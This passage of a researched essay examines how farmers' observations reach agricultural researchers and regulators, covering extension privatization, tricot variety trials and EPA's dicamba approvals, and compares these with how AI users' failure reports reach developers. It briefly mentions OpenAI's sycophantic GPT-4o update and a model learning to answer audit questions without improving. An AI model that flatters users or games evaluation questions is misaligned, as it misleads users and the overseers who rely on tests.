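The report is worth 25 times what it costs, but the adviser would lose 400 euros by writing it, even if the clients paid everything they could expect to gain from it.

By the same arithmetic, an association with 2,000 member farms could expect a gain of 5,000 euros for its members and would have good reason to pay for the report. A transfer to a large association should therefore harm feedback less than a sale to a small firm. Bodies that collect a levy from a whole industry should do better still. Britain's Milk Development Council, for example, paid for research and advice with a charge on every litre of milk sold. These are predictions, and they may not hold, because an association can have the right incentive while its members keep their observations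 to themselves, as Huang's growers did.

A salaried public adviser loses no fees by writing a report but, as under T&V, usually gains nothing either.

Critics of the Dutch market for farm knowledge argued more broadly that new farming methods come from many small exchanges among farmers, advisers and researchers. Few of these exchanges would take place, they said, if somebody had to pay for each one.

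Economists disagree about whether governments should pay for extension. Pannell Discussions' *Agricultural extension in 10 years* (2013) counts two-way information flow between farmers and researchers among the main reasons to keep funding public extension. Hone, in *Charging For Agricultural Extension Services*, finds a strong efficiency case for charging for most extension, and argues that benefits to third parties do not by themselves justify a subsidy. Hone's caution is sensible, because whether to pay for feedback depends partly on whether researchers will use it. If only one report in 1,000 led to a better recommendation, the expected gain in the example would fall to 250 euros, and the report would not be worth writing, whoever paid for it.

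### The work that no client sees

Advisers also do work that clients never see, and this work can bring farmers' problems into research. *Transformations of agricultural extension services in the EU* (Labarthe and Laurent, 2009) divides extension into a front office, where advisers deal with farmers, and a back office, where they run trials, keep databases and follow new research. After the Second World War, the state and farmers' unions in many European countries jointly managed and funded the experimental stations.

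Labarthe and Laurent compared three kinds of provider that had come to dominate advice to cereal growers in parts of France, Germany and the Netherlands. Their main example is mycotoxins, poisons that fungi can leave in grain. European rules limit how much of them grain may contain, while other rules limit the fungicides that would help. Growers need to know which combinations of soil, weather and farming practice are risky, and someone has to run local trials to find out.

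| Provider | How farmers pay | How it learns about a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of seed and chemicals | Through their trade with the supplier | Its own trials, with help from manufacturers |
| Independent consultants | Fees | Training and new recruits, with no local trials |
| Software firms | The price of the program | Scientific journals |

Independent consultants have no product to sell, which makes their advice more trustworthy, but they ran no trials. The suppliers did, mainly to see how well products worked for their clients. A supplier has much less reason to test whether a different crop rotation would make a fungicide unnecessary.

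Labarthe and Laurent list a weakening of organised feedback from farmers on applied research among the consequences of privatization. They also note that several joint bodies in which farmers' unions helped to plan extension had disappeared, including one in France and one in the Netherlands. Their 2013 journal article, *Privatization of agricultural extension services in the EU*, concludes that the restructured back office does not serve the interests of small farms.

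This neglect can sustain itself. Labarthe found in field research that farmers with small holdings knew little about mycotoxins, although advisers discussed them constantly with larger farms. The small farmers therefore rarely asked for help, and nobody discussed with them which solutions to test on farms like theirs. A provider could easily take the lack of requests to mean that small farms had no mycotoxin problem.

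Some figures in the same paper suggest that privatization is less to blame, however. The 2000 farm census in the Rhône-Alpes region of France asked farmers whether they had had contact with an adviser at least three times in the past year. Among field-crop farms, 69 of the 271 largest had that much contact with a development organisation, usually a chamber of agriculture, compared with none of the 701 smallest. This advice was free or almost free, so fees cannot explain the gap.

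In *How does commercialisation impact on the provision of farm advisory services?*, Prager and colleagues (2016) surveyed 227 advisory organisations in four European countries and compared private ones that charged for advice with public, farmer-run and non-governmental ones. The private organisations had fewer farms per adviser and gave more advice one to one. They trained their advisers about as much as the others but invested considerably less in research and development, and relied on networks of peers and cooperation with other consultancies and public authorities.

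That comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show that any organisation cut its research after a reform, and many of the private firms may never have done any. Still, its results are consistent with the smaller study's on what fees tend not to pay for. The evidence that commercial advisers do less back-office work is therefore stronger than the evidence that researchers hear less from farmers, though doing less of that work is a likely cause of researchers hearing less.

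The seller's motives also affect which kinds of problem it looks for. Dhiab, Labarthe and Laurent (2020), in *How the performance rationales of organisations providing farm advice explain persistent difficulties*, studied everyone who advised seed potato growers in France, including grower-owned organisations, firms that gave advice to support their sales, consultancies and semi-public bodies. Each type designed its advice and background work around its own idea of profitability, which helped explain why some paid attention to pesticides' effects on health and the environment while others ignored them.

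### What paying clients improve

Fees do remedy public extension's lack of accountability to farmers. According to Anderson and Feder, when a small group of farmers hires its own adviser, the members decide what they want to know and can judge whether they got it, so the adviser is accountable to them and the advice is likely to be better. Sharing the cost also stops members of the group from benefiting without paying. But poorer farmers may buy less advice than would be good for them, partly because they find it harder to judge its value in advance.

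Public extension is also a low baseline for judging privatization. A survey in Rivera and Alex's collection covers 106 Ugandan farmers in the years just before the country began contracting out its advice. Only eight said they had begun telling anyone about their farming needs before 1991. The number had risen to 93 by 2000, after public extension and research adopted methods that involved farmers more. But they had mostly told other farmers, and only 38 had told a visiting researcher. Older conversations are easier to forget, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

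Privatization therefore seems to make farmers more likely to report problems to advisers, but make those reports less likely to be forwarded. In the invented example from the earlier discussion of T&V, 60 of 10,000 failures reached someone who could act. Suppose that fees double the chance that a farmer tells the adviser, from 0.2 to 0.4, but cut the chance that anyone forwards the record from 0.4 to 0.1. Only 30 failures would then get through, so scientists would hear less even though clients could correctly say that their advisers listened better.

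The results also depend on what else a government does. According to the 2017 editorial, strong public policy and regional public-private partnerships softened the effects of privatization in Norway. In one region of Peru, small farmers were not excluded, since more of them were using advice, but the advice was tied to the sale of farm supplies and raised their costs.

A survey published in 2021 gives some idea of how funding shapes what advisers care about. In it, 942 advisers in four countries chose their three most important objectives from a list of ten. Advisers in Argentina and Brazil, where extension is still largely public, more often chose national policy aims, such as improving farmers' quality of life. Those in Australia and New Zealand, where private funding is more important, more often chose solving the problems farmers brought to them. But they also gave more weight to protecting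 natural resources, which is a public aim, perhaps because their clients had to comply with environmental rules.

Advisers' priorities therefore broadly matched those of their funders, although regulation may have brought public aims into private advice. Only 38 of the answers came from Australia and 19 from New Zealand, and none of the samples was random. The survey also recorded what advisers valued, but not whether they ever told a scientist about a failed crop.

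### Who is paid to carry an AI user's report?

Most channels for reporting AI failures have always belonged to companies, so there is no loss of an earlier public service to measure. We can still ask whose reports someone earns money by passing on. The answers below are inferences from who pays whom and from cases already described, because the farm studies cannot show how AI companies treat their customers.

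An AI developer is more like a seed or chemical supplier than an independent consultant, because it sells the technology and can change it. When it fixes a fault, all its customers benefit and are more likely to stay. It therefore has a reason to pay for reports of faults, one that a consultant with 40 clients lacks. This may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI acted once they understood the failures their users had described.

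But Labarthe and Laurent found that suppliers tried to match the number and length of their visits to the amount of business each farmer brought. An AI developer has the same incentive. It can place an engineer with a customer whose contract is worth millions and pay a bounty to a researcher who finds a security flaw. Someone using a free chatbot brings in too little money to justify a conversation, so the developer offers a feedback button instead.

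Free users may still have considerable influence when many of them encounter the same failure, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update. Users are most likely to go unheard when they encounter an uncommon failure and bring in little revenue. For example, speakers of a minority language in which a chatbot gives subtly wrong medical advice may be too few to change the feedback totals.

A closer counterpart to the independent consultant is a firm that installs other companies' models for hospitals or offices. Suppose such a firm learns that a hospital's AI tool leaves drugs out of summaries. The hospital will pay it to add an instruction to the tool or switch to another model. Nobody pays the firm to document the failure for the developer, and it may prefer to keep a useful workaround for its next client. The firm serves its client promptly and attentively, but the fault remains in the tools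 other hospitals use.

Developers face the same problem as the consultant when a flaw affects several companies' models. A developer that warns its competitors takes on the burden of doing so, while they share the benefit. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers sharing such warnings.

A company could survey its users to find out what it is missing, but like ADAS it would hear only from people who had stayed. A survey of hospitals that buy the tool would also leave out patients. When a patient notices the missing drug, the report will reach the developer only if a nurse or doctor passes it on without being paid to.

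## Does it help to give farmers a part in the research itself?

By the time a farmer complains about a new crop variety, researchers have already chosen what to breed and spent the money. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, scientists at CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, began to think they should involve farmers sooner. Farmers could help choose the research questions and run the trials.

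*Farmer First* (Chambers, Pacey and Thrupp, 1989) argues for giving farmers a part in research. The green revolution, which spread high-yielding varieties from the 1960s, had succeeded mainly on irrigated and well-watered land. More than a billion people lived in rain-fed and fragile areas where agricultural research had disappointed. Farms there are complex and varied, so the book starts from farmers' own ability to innovate. In *International Agricultural Development* (1988), Chambers describes a common sequence in this kind of work, in which farmers analyse a problem, choose something to try and experiment with it, while outsiders advise and support them. Chambers wanted this to complement conventional research, which he thought farmers would always need.

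### Four degrees of participation

"Participation" can mean anything from lending a field to running an experiment. *Resource-Poor Farmer Participation in Research* (Biggs, 1989) reviewed on-farm research in nine countries and distinguished four modes of participation.

| Mode | What farmers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Provide land or services for a trial that scientists design | Soil fertility trials across Bangladesh from 1957 |
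| Consultative | Describe their problems at the start and judge the results at the end, while scientists make most of the decisions | Ecuador's national on-farm programme in its early years |
| Collaborative | Work with scientists as partners throughout | A cattle project in Panama, where each scientist worked with four to ten farms |
| Collegial | Run their own experiments, with scientists' support | Researchers in Zimbabwe who left trial ploughs with farmers between seasons |

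In the collaborative mode, farmers can change the research itself. In Zimbabwe, they suggested laying out a crop trial in strips instead of randomized blocks, because strips made the treatments easier to compare, and the researchers agreed. Farmers there also taught scientists to cut back sorghum in a severe drought so it could regrow when the late rains came. Biggs found only isolated examples of the collegial mode and no whole programme that used it.

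Of the nearly 20 programmes in the review, almost half had moved towards more participation, about a third had stayed the same, and the rest had moved towards less. In Ecuador, researchers came under pressure to test technology from the experiment stations and began choosing farmers who were convenient to work with. One institute in Zimbabwe had a better reason for reducing participation. It had asked farmers and extension workers to manage trials scattered over a wide area, but so many trials failed that its own staff took over much of the work. Trials that farmers run are closer to ordinary farming, but they're harder to learn from if half the plots are lost or the results vary wildly.

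The people running some programmes believed they were following one mode while practising another. Biggs attributes this to how managers allocate money and rewards. A scientist who gets credit for tidy trial data will look for farmers who follow instructions.

Asking for farmers' opinions also achieves little if nobody reads the answers. Nepal's research programmes gave farmers small packets of new seed with printed reply cards for their comments. The packets spread new varieties well, but staff made little effort to collect or analyse the cards. Perhaps because of experiences like this, the anthropologist Bentley, who worked at an agricultural college in Honduras, wrote that participatory research had generated "many programmatic statements and few technologies". Bentley thought it might work best for setting research agendas, or for researchers who could do it full-time.

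### Three unnamed varieties

One participatory method has since produced a great deal of data. It is called tricot, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", and it works like this:

1. Researchers choose a set of varieties to compare, often about a dozen.
2. Each farmer receives seed of three of them, picked at random and without their names.
3. The farmer grows the three in small plots on the farm.
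4. For each trait, such as yield or drought tolerance, the farmer says which variety was best and which was worst. The third takes the middle place.
5. Researchers combine the rankings and then tell farmers the names and the results.

*The tricot approach* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective by people who developed and use the method. They report that in earlier group trials, farmers often visited the plots only a few times and judged them mostly on a field day, and that women and younger people hesitated to contradict senior men. In a tricot trial, each person watches the plants for a whole season and answers alone. With 12 varieties and 150 farms, each variety gets about 37 rankings, which they consider enough to make recommendations.

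Farmers rank the varieties because a ranking needs no scales or training. To turn the rankings into a comparison of all 12 varieties, researchers use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each variety a positive number called its strength. If varieties A, B and C have strengths a, b and c, then:

*chance that a farmer ranks them A, B, C = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)*

The first fraction is the chance that A beats both of the others. The second is the chance that B beats C once A is out of the way. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the result is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The other five orders are also possible:

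| Order | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

So the weakest variety still comes first on one farm in six, and the chance that A beats B is a/(a + b), or 60 per cent in this example. A single farmer's ranking is therefore poor evidence. Researchers work backwards from the rankings to find the strengths that make the whole collection most probable. Because the sets of three overlap, they can also compare varieties that no farmer grew side by side.

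The model assumes that this chance stays the same whatever the third variety is. That seems reasonable for most crops, but a tall plant that shaded one of its neighbours would break the assumption.

### What farmers' rankings showed

*Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science* (van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on 12,409 plots: 842 of common bean in Nicaragua, 1,090 of durum wheat in Ethiopia and 10,477 of bread wheat in India. Farmers ranked three varieties each, or four in Ethiopia. The researchers matched each farm's location and planting date with weather records, and in their analysis they allowed the varieties' strengths to vary with the weather.

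In Nicaragua, farmers ranked bean varieties differently where the warmest nights exceeded 18.7°C, close to the temperature at which earlier research had found heat stress in beans. Above that temperature, three varieties known to tolerate heat did better than farmers' own beans. Farmers had not seen the names, so they could not have been repeating a variety's reputation.

Some of the results contradicted official advice. Nicaragua's national catalogue recommended two bean varieties for the study area, and both did worse there than the beans farmers already grew. Two of the three heat-tolerant varieties did better than these, but the catalogue recommended them only for warm areas elsewhere. In India, a wheat released in 1996 narrowly outperformed one from 2011 that a national institute was promoting.

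The improvements are modest, though. In the model, the newly recommended variety would beat the best previously recommended one 58 to 60 per cent of the time in Nicaragua, 59 to 65 per cent in Ethiopia and 51 to 62 per cent in India. A variety that does better only 51 per cent of the time is hardly worth a farmer's trouble. Averaged over 15 years of weather, Nicaraguan farmers' own beans were also slightly more likely to come first than any of the new varieties, so a farmer who had kept the old seed may have been making a sensible choice.

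### What a ranking adds to a complaint

If researchers receive 40 complaints about one wheat variety and 10 about another, the first variety might be worse, or four times as many farmers might grow it, or its growers might live nearer to an extension office. In a tricot trial, researchers know who grew each variety and ask all of them, so they hear about successes as well as failures.

Asking everyone also helps with one of the main reasons observations don't get from farms to laboratories, which is that farmers don't tell an agent about them. In the trials in Nicaragua, Ethiopia and India, field agents visited the farmers to collect the rankings, so farmers didn't have to decide whether a problem was serious enough to report or find somebody to report it to. Some farmers will still drop out, and the results will be biased if those whose crops died are the hardest to reach.

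A ranking can't replace a complaint, because it covers only what researchers thought to ask about. A farmer who ranks three varieties for yield has no obvious place to mention that the leaves made the goats ill. And a farmer with three bad varieties still has to rank one of them first. Cassava growers in Nigeria found a remedy for this second problem when they proposed planting their own preferred variety next to the three on trial, and researchers there adopted the idea.

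Breeders and the authorities that approve new varieties had a different objection, that rankings do not show how many tonnes a variety yields. De Sousa and colleagues suggest weighing the harvest on some of the farms and using the rankings from all of them to make those measurements more precise. In Rwanda, tricot also cost 27 per cent less per plot than a conventional trial, after an adjustment for its weaker statistical design.

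In at least one case, farmers' rankings influenced an official decision. In 2021, a cowpea breeding programme in Nigeria asked 320 farmers to test 18 candidate varieties. One variety was released the following year, with the farmers' rankings as evidence of how it performed on farms.

Yet farmers who had taken part in tricot trials in Central America were hardly more likely to adopt a new variety than those in group trials. Three years later, 146 of 739 tricot farmers were still growing a variety they had received, compared with 74 of 394 in the group trials, about a fifth in each case. Even a good trial can only identify the best of the varieties breeders supply, and this result led de Sousa and colleagues to ask whether breeders were designing varieties that met farmers' needs in the first place.

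Researchers in Kenya and Uganda therefore asked farmers earlier. They showed 2,400 farmers videos in which a seed dealer described maize varieties, some of them hypothetical, such as one for chicken feed and another for growing among other crops. Each farmer watched three videos and chose among the varieties. Preferences varied by country and gender. This gives farmers some influence over what breeders work on, although the researchers still chose the options.

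### Networks of farmers who do research

Nelson, Coe and Haussmann (2016), in *Farmer Research Networks as a Strategy for Matching Diverse Options and Contexts*, go further and propose that groups of farmers join together, agree on what to investigate, run experiments on their own land and share the data, with support from researchers and development organisations.

They want large numbers because the best choice often depends on the farm. In simplified form, their reasoning is:

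*advantage of a new practice on a particular farm = its average advantage + the difference that this kind of farm makes*

Suppose a fertilizer package earns an average of 20 euros more per farm. If soil type adds or subtracts only 5 euros, everyone should use the package. But if good soil adds 40 euros and poor soil subtracts 40, farmers on good soil gain 60 euros and farmers on poor soil lose 20. Researchers can't discover how much soil type matters from a few trials on similar land, but they might from hundreds of farms.

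Such a network would need several things that most research systems lack:

- **Organised farmers.** A federation in Niger had 12,742 members in 2014, and Nelson and colleagues think it could involve thousands of them in a single trial. They found fewer organisations this strong in eastern and southern Africa.
- **Simple experiments.** A trial has to help the individual farmer make a decision, make sense to the neighbours who compare results, and still produce data that scientists can use.
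- **Different extension work.** Agents would have to help farmers investigate a question instead of supplying the answer.
- **Results that come back.** In 2016, Nelson and colleagues knew of no system that let farmers and agents see their own data almost as soon as they had collected it.
- **Rules on data.** Precise locations help scientists match results with soil and weather, but can also identify a household.
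- **Early benefits.** Farmers with little money or time need a reason to continue after the first season.

This proposal comes from people connected with a foundation that funds such research, so it is not evidence that the networks work. But parts of the idea already exist. By 2010, a network of about 35,000 farmers in the Philippines had bred more than 1,000 rice varieties. That network is much closer to Biggs's collegial mode than anything in the 1989 review.

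### Field schools had a different purpose

Farmer field schools are probably the best-known form of participatory extension, but they are a way of training farmers rather than informing researchers. FAO introduced them in Indonesia in 1989, after heavy pesticide use on rice had led to outbreaks of resistant pests. Selected farmers trained for 8 to 12 weeks, observing and experimenting in the field. The schools then spread to the Philippines and eventually to more than 78 countries.

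The evaluations reviewed in *Humanising agricultural extension* (Cook, Satizábal and Curnow, 2021) disagree. Some found that farmers used less pesticide and produced more, while others found no economic or environmental benefit. Two studies of Indonesia, from 2003 and 2004, found that the training had not improved farmers' livelihoods and that graduates had not passed on what they learned to other farmers. Possible reasons included a complicated message, poor attendance and uneven teaching. Critics of these comparisons said that villages with and without schools differed in irrigation and farm size, and that information might have spread between them.

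We would learn little about feedback even from a clearly disappointing result, because the schools were set up to teach farmers. Groups around the world ran a great many experiments in them, but according to Nelson and colleagues, nobody systematically collected the results. Organisers treated the experiments as lessons in principles that scientists already knew. If one group found that a recommended practice failed on its soil, probably nobody outside the village heard about it.

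### Participation without power

Cook and colleagues think participatory methods mostly left experts in control. Experts still set the objectives, usually greater production through new technology, and used participation to persuade farmers to adopt it. Organisers wrote the field schools' lessons centrally. Entry requirements such as literacy limited access for women, indigenous people and farmers with little land, and local elites often gained the most. Cook and colleagues argue in their review that extension workers turned questions about power into technical ones, such as how best to hold a meeting.

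Ashby, of the International Potato Center, makes a related criticism of participatory plant breeding, arguing that reformers put too much effort into changing research bureaucracies that were not accountable to poor farmers for meeting their needs. The old model of passing technology down to farmers then returned.

Both arguments draw on reviews and long experience, and neither is based on a measure of how often farmers changed a decision. They may also expect too much of a method, since ranking bean varieties can't redistribute land. But they identify a real weakness in tricot. Breeders usually choose the varieties in the trial and the traits farmers rank, and they decide what to do afterwards. By Biggs's definitions, that makes most tricot trials consultative, however much work the farmers do. De Sousa and colleagues say that how breeding programmes respond to the results still needs research.

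Two ways of giving farmers a say in those decisions would matter more than a better questionnaire. Farmers could elect committees, or breeders could promise in advance to drop any variety that loses to farmers' own seed.

### AI users as testers

AI developers already run something like the ranking trial. OpenAI, for example, has users compare answers side by side. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, let visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers ranked the chatbots using the Bradley-Terry model, the two-item version of the Plackett-Luce model.

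These comparisons share tricot's main advantage over complaints, since people say which answer was better even when nothing has gone wrong. But farmers judge a variety after growing it for a season, whereas users judge an answer within seconds of reading it, before they have put it to use. So users may prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds confident, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

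A closer copy of tricot would have users judge AI output after checking it, as farmers judge varieties after the harvest. The design below is inferred from the farm trials, and its benefits for AI are untested. Suppose a nurse receives three summaries of the same patient's record, written by three unnamed versions of an AI tool, checks them against the chart, and ranks them for completeness. The nurse could also compare them with a colleague's summary, as the Nigerian farmers used their own cassava for comparison, so that researchers would notice if all three AI versions were worse than existing practice. With enough hospitals, researchers could also see whether the ranking changed between surgical and psychiatric wards, as the ranking of beans changed with warm nights.

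Checking a chart would take a nurse far more time than a click. This would also work badly for rare failures. If a tool leaves out a drug in one summary out of 1,000, most nurses in a small trial will never see it happen, so hospitals would still need a way to report such failures.

In a user-led audit, users also decide what to test. Speakers of a minority language could write medical questions that people in their community ask, put them to several models, and have a local nurse check the answers. This is closer to Biggs's collaborative and collegial modes, and it could reveal problems that a developer's staff would not think to look for. A developer can also put the same questions to its next model in an afternoon, while a breeder has to wait another season to repeat a farm trial. But if the developer trains the model on those questions, the model may learn to answer them without improving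 at similar ones, so the users should keep some private.

None of this obliges a developer to act. OpenAI changed GPT-4o and Anthropic changed Claude Code in response to complaints, not tests that users had designed. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts. People outside the company would probably have even less influence, unless the developer had agreed beforehand which results would delay a release.

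## When do reports from the field change a regulator's decision?

A regulator can make a product's approval depend on how it performs in use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in 2016, when it approved new forms of the weedkiller dicamba for two years. The approvals would lapse unless EPA found that damage outside the sprayed fields was not occurring at "unacceptable frequencies or levels". The damage was greater than EPA had expected, but the agency renewed the approvals, and they stayed in force until a court ended them.

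The fullest account is the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), which draws on EPA's emails, the maker's studies, and letters from farmers and scientists. Judges who review an agency look for flaws in its reasoning, so the opinion covers the damage in more detail than the views of farmers who welcomed the product.

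### A weedkiller that drifted

Dicamba kills broad-leaved plants, and American farmers have used it for more than fifty years. Its droplets can blow away during spraying. It can also turn to vapour hours or days later and drift, sometimes for a mile or more. Farmers therefore mostly used it to clear fields before a crop came up.

By the early 2000s, many weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, the main ingredient of Monsanto's Roundup. Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that could survive another weedkiller, dicamba. Monsanto and two other companies also reformulated dicamba so that less of it would evaporate. Farmers who planted the new seed could spray dicamba over a growing crop in warm weather, but neighbours with ordinary soybeans bore much of the risk.

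Monsanto tested its version on 3.4 acres in Georgia and 9.6 acres in Texas, and did not let independent researchers study it. EPA relied partly on these trials when it concluded that the new formulations and the rules on the label were "expected to eliminate any offsite exposures". The label banned spraying in winds above 15 miles an hour, for example, and required a downwind buffer of at least 110 feet.

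In 2017, the first season, farmers planted dicamba-tolerant seed on 27 million acres. They sprayed almost 8 million pounds of dicamba over growing soybeans. In earlier years, soybeans had received an average of 537,000 pounds a year. Trials on two small fields could hardly show what would happen when farmers across whole districts sprayed in the same hot weeks. By the end of the season, state agriculture departments were investigating 2,708 complaints. University weed scientists estimated that dicamba had damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 24 states, or about 4 per cent of the country's soybean acreage.

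### What the specialists added

Complaints alone could not have produced the estimate of acres. States investigate a complaint to find out whether somebody broke the law, and the Kansas Department of Agriculture (2017) warned growers that its investigations would not describe the crop damage, the acres involved or the money lost. The estimate came from Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, who collected estimates from colleagues in other states and published the totals.

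Extension specialists also tried to make individual reports more reliable. *Dicamba Off-Target Injury Reports in Nebraska*, on the University of Nebraska's crop news site CropWatch, told growers to confirm that they had identified the symptoms correctly, check how far the injury spread, take photographs and talk to their neighbours. It gave the state's telephone number for those who then decided to complain.

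Some specialists inspected fields themselves. In most of the soybean fields one specialist visited, the injury was about even across the field, according to CropWatch's *Dicamba Injury Reports Rise in Nebraska*. The specialist took this as a sign of vapour, because wind-blown droplets would probably have done most harm along the edge nearest the sprayed field. The specialist also noted that dicamba sprayed on corn can cause similar symptoms and might explain some cases.

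On 28 July 2017, EPA held a conference call with weed scientists from the affected states. Iowa State University Extension described the call a few days later. The scientists blamed drifting droplets, dirty sprayers, runoff, evaporation, and spraying during temperature inversions, when warm air above traps vapour near the ground. Many applicators had ignored the label, but many others had run into trouble "while doing everything right". Researchers from three universities presented tests showing that the new products evaporated less than the old ones, but that a significant amount could still leave the field at high doses and in hot weather.

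This was probably the most useful information EPA received that summer, because it affected the choice of remedy. Clearer instructions and more training might have been enough if carelessness had caused all the damage, but they would do much less about a chemical that evaporated from a correctly sprayed field. No single complaint could have shown this, since a farmer whose crop has curled leaves seldom knows how the neighbour sprayed.

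### EPA tightens the label and renews

EPA's staff took the reports seriously. That autumn, Reuben Baris, the acting chief of its herbicide branch, told state officials that the agency was "very concerned with what has occurred". Monsanto proposed a stricter label and EPA accepted it. The new label allowed only certified applicators, or people they directly supervised, to spray, and only in daylight and in winds of 3 to 10 miles an hour.

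But EPA did not redo its risk assessment. It told Monsanto it still relied on the earlier work, which had predicted no exposure outside the field.

Farmers planted dicamba-tolerant seed on 56 million acres in 2018, about twice as many as the year before. By mid-July, weed scientists estimated that dicamba had damaged 1.1 million acres of soybeans in 18 states. The estimate a year earlier had been 2.5 million, though it may have covered different states. Andrew Thostenson, a pesticide specialist at North Dakota State University, wrote to Baris that keeping the drift to a reasonable level "is NOT possible".

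On 31 October 2018, EPA renewed the approvals for two years with an even stricter label. Its inspector general later found that political considerations had influenced the decision and that senior managers had changed career scientists' analyses without documenting their reasons, as EPA (2021) acknowledges. The agency said its past leaders "consciously chose to advance a policy outcome" in a way inconsistent with its scientific integrity policy, according to a written response quoted in E&E News' *Trump EPA dodged science policy for weedkiller*.

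Farmers' observations had therefore reached people who could act on them, with good technical support. Better reporting channels would not have changed the outcome.

### Why the court struck the renewal down

The pesticide law let EPA extend the approvals only if doing so would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm, taking economic, social and environmental costs and benefits into account. The Ninth Circuit judges asked whether substantial evidence supported EPA's conclusion, rather than weighing the costs and benefits afresh. They accepted both benefits that EPA had claimed, an extra way to control difficult weeds and slower resistance to other weedkillers, but found six faults in how the agency had treated the costs.

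| What EPA did in 2018 | What the evidence before it showed |
|---|---|
| Used Monsanto's forecast of 40 million acres of tolerant soybeans | Farmers had planted as many as 50 million |
| Took no view on whether complaints overstated or understated the damage | Farmers reported only a small part of it |
| Called the damage "potential" and "alleged" | Baris had confirmed more than 3.6 million damaged acres in 2017 |
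| Ignored the risk that people would not follow the label | At one place in Indiana, June 2018 had only 47 hours of lawful spraying weather |
| Ignored competition between seed companies | Farmers were buying tolerant seed to protect themselves from neighbours' spray |
| Ignored the effect on farming communities | Drift had turned neighbours against each other |

The evidence on the label was more mixed than it appears in the table. In an Illinois trade association's survey, about 66 per cent of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, although the respondents were reporting on their own businesses.

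EPA's treatment of under-reporting is the most instructive of the six. The agency wrote that state regulators, university researchers and some growers thought the complaints understated the damage, while "others" suspected over-reporting. Its footnote for "others" cited only one document, which Monsanto wrote.

Monsanto had received 468 calls about drift by 19 July 2018, compared with 1,002 by the same date in 2017. It evaluated 450 of the 2018 calls and found only eight in which vapour from its product was a possible cause. It blamed older dicamba products that farmers had sprayed on nearby corn. It also argued that publicity had led people to notice and report damage that had probably been there for years.

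Publicity can have that effect, so the argument deserved checking. But farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades with few complaints from neighbours, and its use had fallen from at least 21 per cent of corn acreage in the mid-1990s to about 12 per cent in 2012. The court found no sign that Monsanto had asked the corn growers what they had sprayed.

Iowa's records allow a rough check of Monsanto's explanation. By 20 July 2017, the state had 46 dicamba cases, ten involving spraying on corn and 36 involving the new soybeans, according to Iowa State University Extension. So that explanation may have fitted about a fifth of Iowa's cases. Monsanto's figure of eight also covers only vapour, so it leaves out callers who had lost just as much to windblown spray.

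The evidence of under-reporting came from people who saw many fields. In 2018, Robert Hartzler of Iowa State University surveyed the university's field agronomists. Most said that farmers had contacted the state in fewer than 25 per cent of dicamba cases, and none said that farmers had done so in most cases. An official at the Indiana state chemist's office estimated that one affected farmer in ten filed a complaint. Baris himself had said in a presentation that not all crop damage was reported to the state departments.

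These were informed guesses, but they all supported the same conclusion, and EPA had only the maker's argument against it. The court objected that EPA had treated the question as open when nearly all its evidence supported one answer, though it did not demand an exact figure.

The ruling came on 3 June 2020, after many farmers had bought seed and spray for the season. An earlier challenge to the 2016 approval had failed because EPA renewed the approval before the judges ruled, which left them nothing to decide. A short approval makes a regulator reconsider, but it can expire before a court can review it.

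### Approved, struck down and approved again

In October 2020, EPA approved three dicamba products with new measures that it expected to prevent crop damage. The following season, there were about 3,500 incident reports and more than a million acres of allegedly damaged soybeans. EPA saw little change in the number, severity or extent of incidents, and said the reports significantly understated the true number. But three growers' groups said the data might have significant gaps, according to AgWeb's *EPA Issues Report Indicating More Restrictions May Be Warranted on Dicamba Use*.

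EPA lost in court a second time in February 2024, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona decided *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The judge struck down the approvals because EPA had not given the public the required notice and chance to comment. DTN's *Dicamba Availability in Question After Court Vacates EPA Registrations* quotes his criticism of the agency's "circular approach to assessing risk". EPA was so confident that its restrictions would stop the drift that it had not assessed the harm drift would do. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Wipes Out EPA’s Approval of Three Weedkillers* (2024) reports that the harms it missed included conflict between neighbours.

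EPA let farmers use some existing dicamba stocks in 2024, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *The Deal with Dicamba*. In 2025, farmers had no approved dicamba product to spray over these crops.

On 6 February 2026, EPA again approved three dicamba products. The new limits halve the amount of dicamba that farmers may use in a year, double the dose of an additive that reduces evaporation, and ban spraying when the forecast reaches 95°F (EPA 2026). The agency promises to review incident reports before it considers any further approval. It had first proposed an approval of at least fifteen years, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, but settled on one that expires in February 2028. The groups that won the earlier cases have petitioned the Ninth Circuit again.

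One of those groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, has obtained records of how EPA chose the restrictions. Its *Documents* (2026) reports that EPA offered several options to Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, and that the final restrictions closely resemble those Bayer picked in May 2025. The Center is a party to the dispute, and regulators often consult manufacturers, but farmers with damaged soybeans are unlikely to have been offered a similar choice. The Center has since sued for more documents, as it announced in *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026).

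Over ten years, reports from the field led EPA to rewrite the label several times, once within months. They helped remove the products only when people outside the agency could use the reports in court.

### How to read a complaint count

Regulators often have a count of complaints and want to know how much damage there was. Leaving mistaken reports aside for the moment, the chain of losses from the discussion of T&V shortens to this:

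*reports = failures × chance that someone notices and blames the right cause × chance that they then report it*

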